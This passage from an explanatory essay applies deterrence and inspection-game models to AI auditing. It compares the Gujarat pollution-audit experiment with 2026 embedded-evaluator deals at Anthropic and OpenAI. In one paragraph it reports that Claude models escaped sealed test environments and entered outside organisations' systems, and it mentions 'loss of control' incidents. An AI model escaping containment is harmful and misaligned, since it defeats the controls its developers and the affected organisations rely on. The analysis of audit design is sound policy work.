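| 3 percent | €600 million | 71 percent | €428 million |

Raising the violation rate from 1 to 2 percent doubles the provider's gain but less than doubles the chance of detection, so the provider does better by breaking the rule more often. A sample of 55 would deter a rate of 2 percent. At 3 percent the gain equals the cap on the fine, so the fine doesn't deter at any sample size.

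The calculation favors the regulator because it uses the maximum fine. The European Commission can fine these providers only for intentional or negligent infringements, and must consider how serious the infringements were and how long they lasted. One bad answer among 41 would hardly justify a €600 million fine, so the example assumes that the first finding leads to an investigation that uncovers the rest.

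### Losses beyond the fine

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If this removes the whole gain, a provider that is caught loses g as well as L, and the condition becomes q(L + g) > g. Deterring cheating for a gain of €700 million then requires a detection probability of about 54 percent, or 77 cases. But a recall removes much less of the gain if the provider has already earned most of the money.

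Customers may leave, and other authorities may sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face's systems and other incidents. The state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says show a "loss of control". If such losses added €300 million to the fine, a provider that kept its gain of €700 million would need to face a 78 percent chance of detection to be deterred, which requires a sample of 150 cases. A regulator should not rely on these losses, though, because they are hard to predict and customers may have few alternatives.

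Penalties also create a reason to obstruct the audit. The AI Act applies the same cap to a provider that refuses the Commission access to its model. If a proven violation would cost the provider €900 million in total and a refusal at most €600 million, refusing is cheaper. Shavit proposes treating a state's refusal of chip inspections as a sign of guilt, and that would make sense here too.

### When the auditor can choose whether to check

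So far the auditor's sample has been fixed. But audits cost money, and an auditor who expects everyone to comply has a reason to skip them. Game theorists began analysing this problem for arms control in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir survey the results in *Inspection Games* (2002).

In a simple version, the auditor decides whether to check while the party decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's choice. Suppose a check costs €20 million and always finds a violation in time to prevent the harm, while a missed violation does €400 million of harm. The gain is again €200 million and the penalty €600 million. The payoffs, in millions of euros, are:

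| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Auditor −20, party 0 | Auditor −20, party −400 |
| Auditor does not check | Auditor 0, party 0 | Auditor −400, party +200 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the party always complies, the auditor saves money by not checking. The party then gains by violating, which makes checking worthwhile for the auditor, so the party goes back to complying. In equilibrium, both sides therefore have to be unpredictable.

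Let x be the chance that the auditor checks and y the chance that the party violates. The party is indifferent between violating and complying when 200 − 600x = 0, so x is one third. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when 20 = 400y, so y is 5 percent. In general, if a check costs K and a missed violation does damage D,

x = g/L and y = K/D.

The penalty affects only x, the auditor's checking rate. Doubling the penalty to €1.2 billion halves x to one sixth, but the party still violates 5 percent of the time. If the party violated less often, checks would no longer be worth their cost, the auditor would stop making them, and the party would start violating again. This result assumes that the auditor gains nothing from the penalty and can freely adjust its checking rate. A higher penalty deters violations until the auditor adjusts.

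In this model, violations become rarer only if checks cost less or a missed violation costs the auditor more. That second cost, D, includes only the damage the auditor cares about, which may be much less than the damage to society. An auditor who bears only €40 million of the €400 million in harm will tolerate a violation rate of 50 percent.

### Announcing a checking rate

The auditor can do better by committing to a checking rate in advance, as Maschler showed in *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game* (1966). Suppose the auditor announces a 34 percent chance of a check, and the party believes it. The expected penalty is then €204 million, slightly more than the gain from cheating, so the party complies. The auditor spends €6.8 million on average, compared with an expected loss of €20 million in the equilibrium without commitment. With commitment, a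 higher penalty also helps the auditor. If the penalty doubles, a checking rate of 17 percent is enough, which halves the auditor's average spending.

The difficulty is that the auditor has to keep checking even though it never finds a violation. After several clean years, someone responsible for the budget will probably propose cutting the audits, and the audited party has reason to break the rules as soon as it expects the proposal to succeed. A legal duty to check at a stated rate makes the auditor's promise to keep checking more credible, as does a public record of how many checks it has made.

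Timing complicates the problem. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Dresher studied how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over several periods. The smallest case has one inspection, two periods and a party that can violate at most once. The party sees when the inspector has used the inspection, and the inspector loses as much from an undetected violation as it gains from a detected one.

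The inspector should use the inspection in the first period with a probability of only one third, because once it is used, the party can safely violate in the second period. If the inspector tossed a fair coin, the party could wait and have a 50 percent chance of a safe violation. At one third, the party's expected payoff is the same whether it waits or violates at once.

### Checks in every stratum

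A strategic party also chooses where to violate, and will prefer the stratum where the expected penalty is lowest relative to the gain. To deter violations everywhere, the auditor has to check at least a fraction g/L of the cases in each stratum, where g and L are that stratum's gain and penalty.

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 credit decisions of three kinds and pays €20,000 for each unlawful decision the auditor finds:

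| Stratum | Decisions | Gain from each violation | Fraction to check | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | 90,000 | €20 | 0.1 percent | 90 |
| Car loans | 8,000 | €200 | 1 percent | 80 |
| Mortgages | 2,000 | €1,000 | 5 percent | 100 |

With slightly more than these 270 checks, violations are unprofitable in every stratum. If the auditor drew 270 cases from the whole population, each violation would carry an expected penalty of €54, which would protect applicants for consumer loans but not other applicants. If the auditor moved all the checks to mortgages, the lender could violate the rules for other loans without risk. The IAEA's inspectors sample every uranium store for a similar reason.

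Spreading a small budget across all strata can also be a mistake. With 135 checks divided in the same proportions, the expected penalty would be half the gain in every stratum, and the lender would violate everywhere. Fully deterring violations in the strata where they do the most harm would be better. The legislator could also raise the penalty where the gain is high. A penalty of €100,000 for mortgages would reduce the checks needed there from 100 to 20. If reviewers miss half of the unlawful mortgage decisions, the number of checks needed doubles under either penalty.

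### Accidents, unknown gains and uncertain punishment

A company is made up of people with their own incentives, so it is not a single rational player. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may break a rule even if the company expects to lose from the violation, and the manager may have left by the time the fine arrives. Personal liability, or bonuses that the company can reclaim, would affect such a manager more directly than a larger corporate fine.

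Some violations happen without anyone choosing to commit them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off, and then entered the systems of outside organisations. Penalties can still help in such cases by giving the developer a reason to spend more on containment. The penalty is then weighed against the money the developer saves on precautions.

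Regulators rarely know how much the audited party would gain by cheating. In the example with the €600 million cap, checking 41 cases deters cheating for a gain of €200 million, while checking 110 deters it for a gain of €400 million. Reading 69 more cases is a small burden compared with the harm from underestimating the gain, so it makes sense to plan for a high estimate. Checking more cases does not help once the gain exceeds the penalty.

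Punishment isn't certain either. If only half of the detected violations led to the full fine, deterring the gain of €200 million would also take 110 cases instead of 41. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that more detection does little if the authorities don't act on what they find. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants hardly reduced their average emissions. The regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, and it was already finding many of them through inspections it chose itself.

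### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an earlier paper by the same four economists, studies what happens when the auditor is unreliable. Gujarat requires certain factories to submit pollution audits by private firms. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

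The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. The researchers and the state regulator changed three things for the others:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements (back-checks).

In the second year, they also paid auditors partly according to their accuracy.

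In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. If all the reported violations were real, the auditors reported only about one violation in eight. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one. Their skills and equipment were the same, so their incentives must have made the difference. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

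This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system. However, they changed selection, payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than, for example, an AI model's tendency to deceive.

The deterrence condition applies to auditors as well. Suppose an auditor expects a false report to bring it €5 million of future work from the client, but would lose €25 million if someone exposed the report. The expected loss then exceeds the gain if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. If a back-check exposes a false report only half the time, more than 40 percent of reports need a back-check.

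### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. At the end of the month, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also included promises about outside auditors.

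The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four layers includes a fine or a rule on who pays the auditor, so any deterrent effect has to come from publicity, the board or existing laws.

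Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

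METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He adds that this assessment began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it.

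METR published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. One case doesn't prove that the lack of payment made METR more candid.

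Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's ordinary system. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but a large commercial partnership can create a similar conflict of interest.

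In November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

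| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | No systematic checks |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | Technicians repeat a random share of the measurements |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | A board committee receives the reports |
| Anthropic and METR (November report) | Anthropic | No payment, but free use of models | Readers, as far as redactions allow |
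| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reporting standards not yet settled |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing | A board committee receives the full findings |

Nonprofit evaluators that refuse payment avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat's ordinary system, where the audited company paid the auditor. But the companies still choose them, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back depends on the company's goodwill. The announced terms also include nothing like Gujarat's back-checks, which repeated the auditors' measurements. A board committee can read a report and ask questions, but this is a much weaker check than repeating the measurements.

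The limits on interviews may matter more than money. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluations do not exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

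When a company gives an assessor an approved list of staff to interview, the audited party is choosing who can be sampled. Suppose 25 of 500 employees know of a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 20 employees chosen at random from all 500 has about a 65 percent chance of meeting at least one of them. If the assessor can interview only people on the approved list and the company leaves those 25 off, the chance is zero.

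According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under a voluntary scheme, publicity is most of the penalty, so a company that controls what the public learns can reduce L as well as q. thezvi considers the four projects valuable but finds that they fall well short of employee-like access and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

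Governments could apply the Gujarat design more fully by having developers pay into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations can assess the most advanced models and some have ties to the developers. Back-checks would be easier to introduce. A second team could repeat a random share of the first team's analyses in the same secure environment, so no more information would have to leave the company.

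Even honest evaluators need such checks. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The outlet's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".
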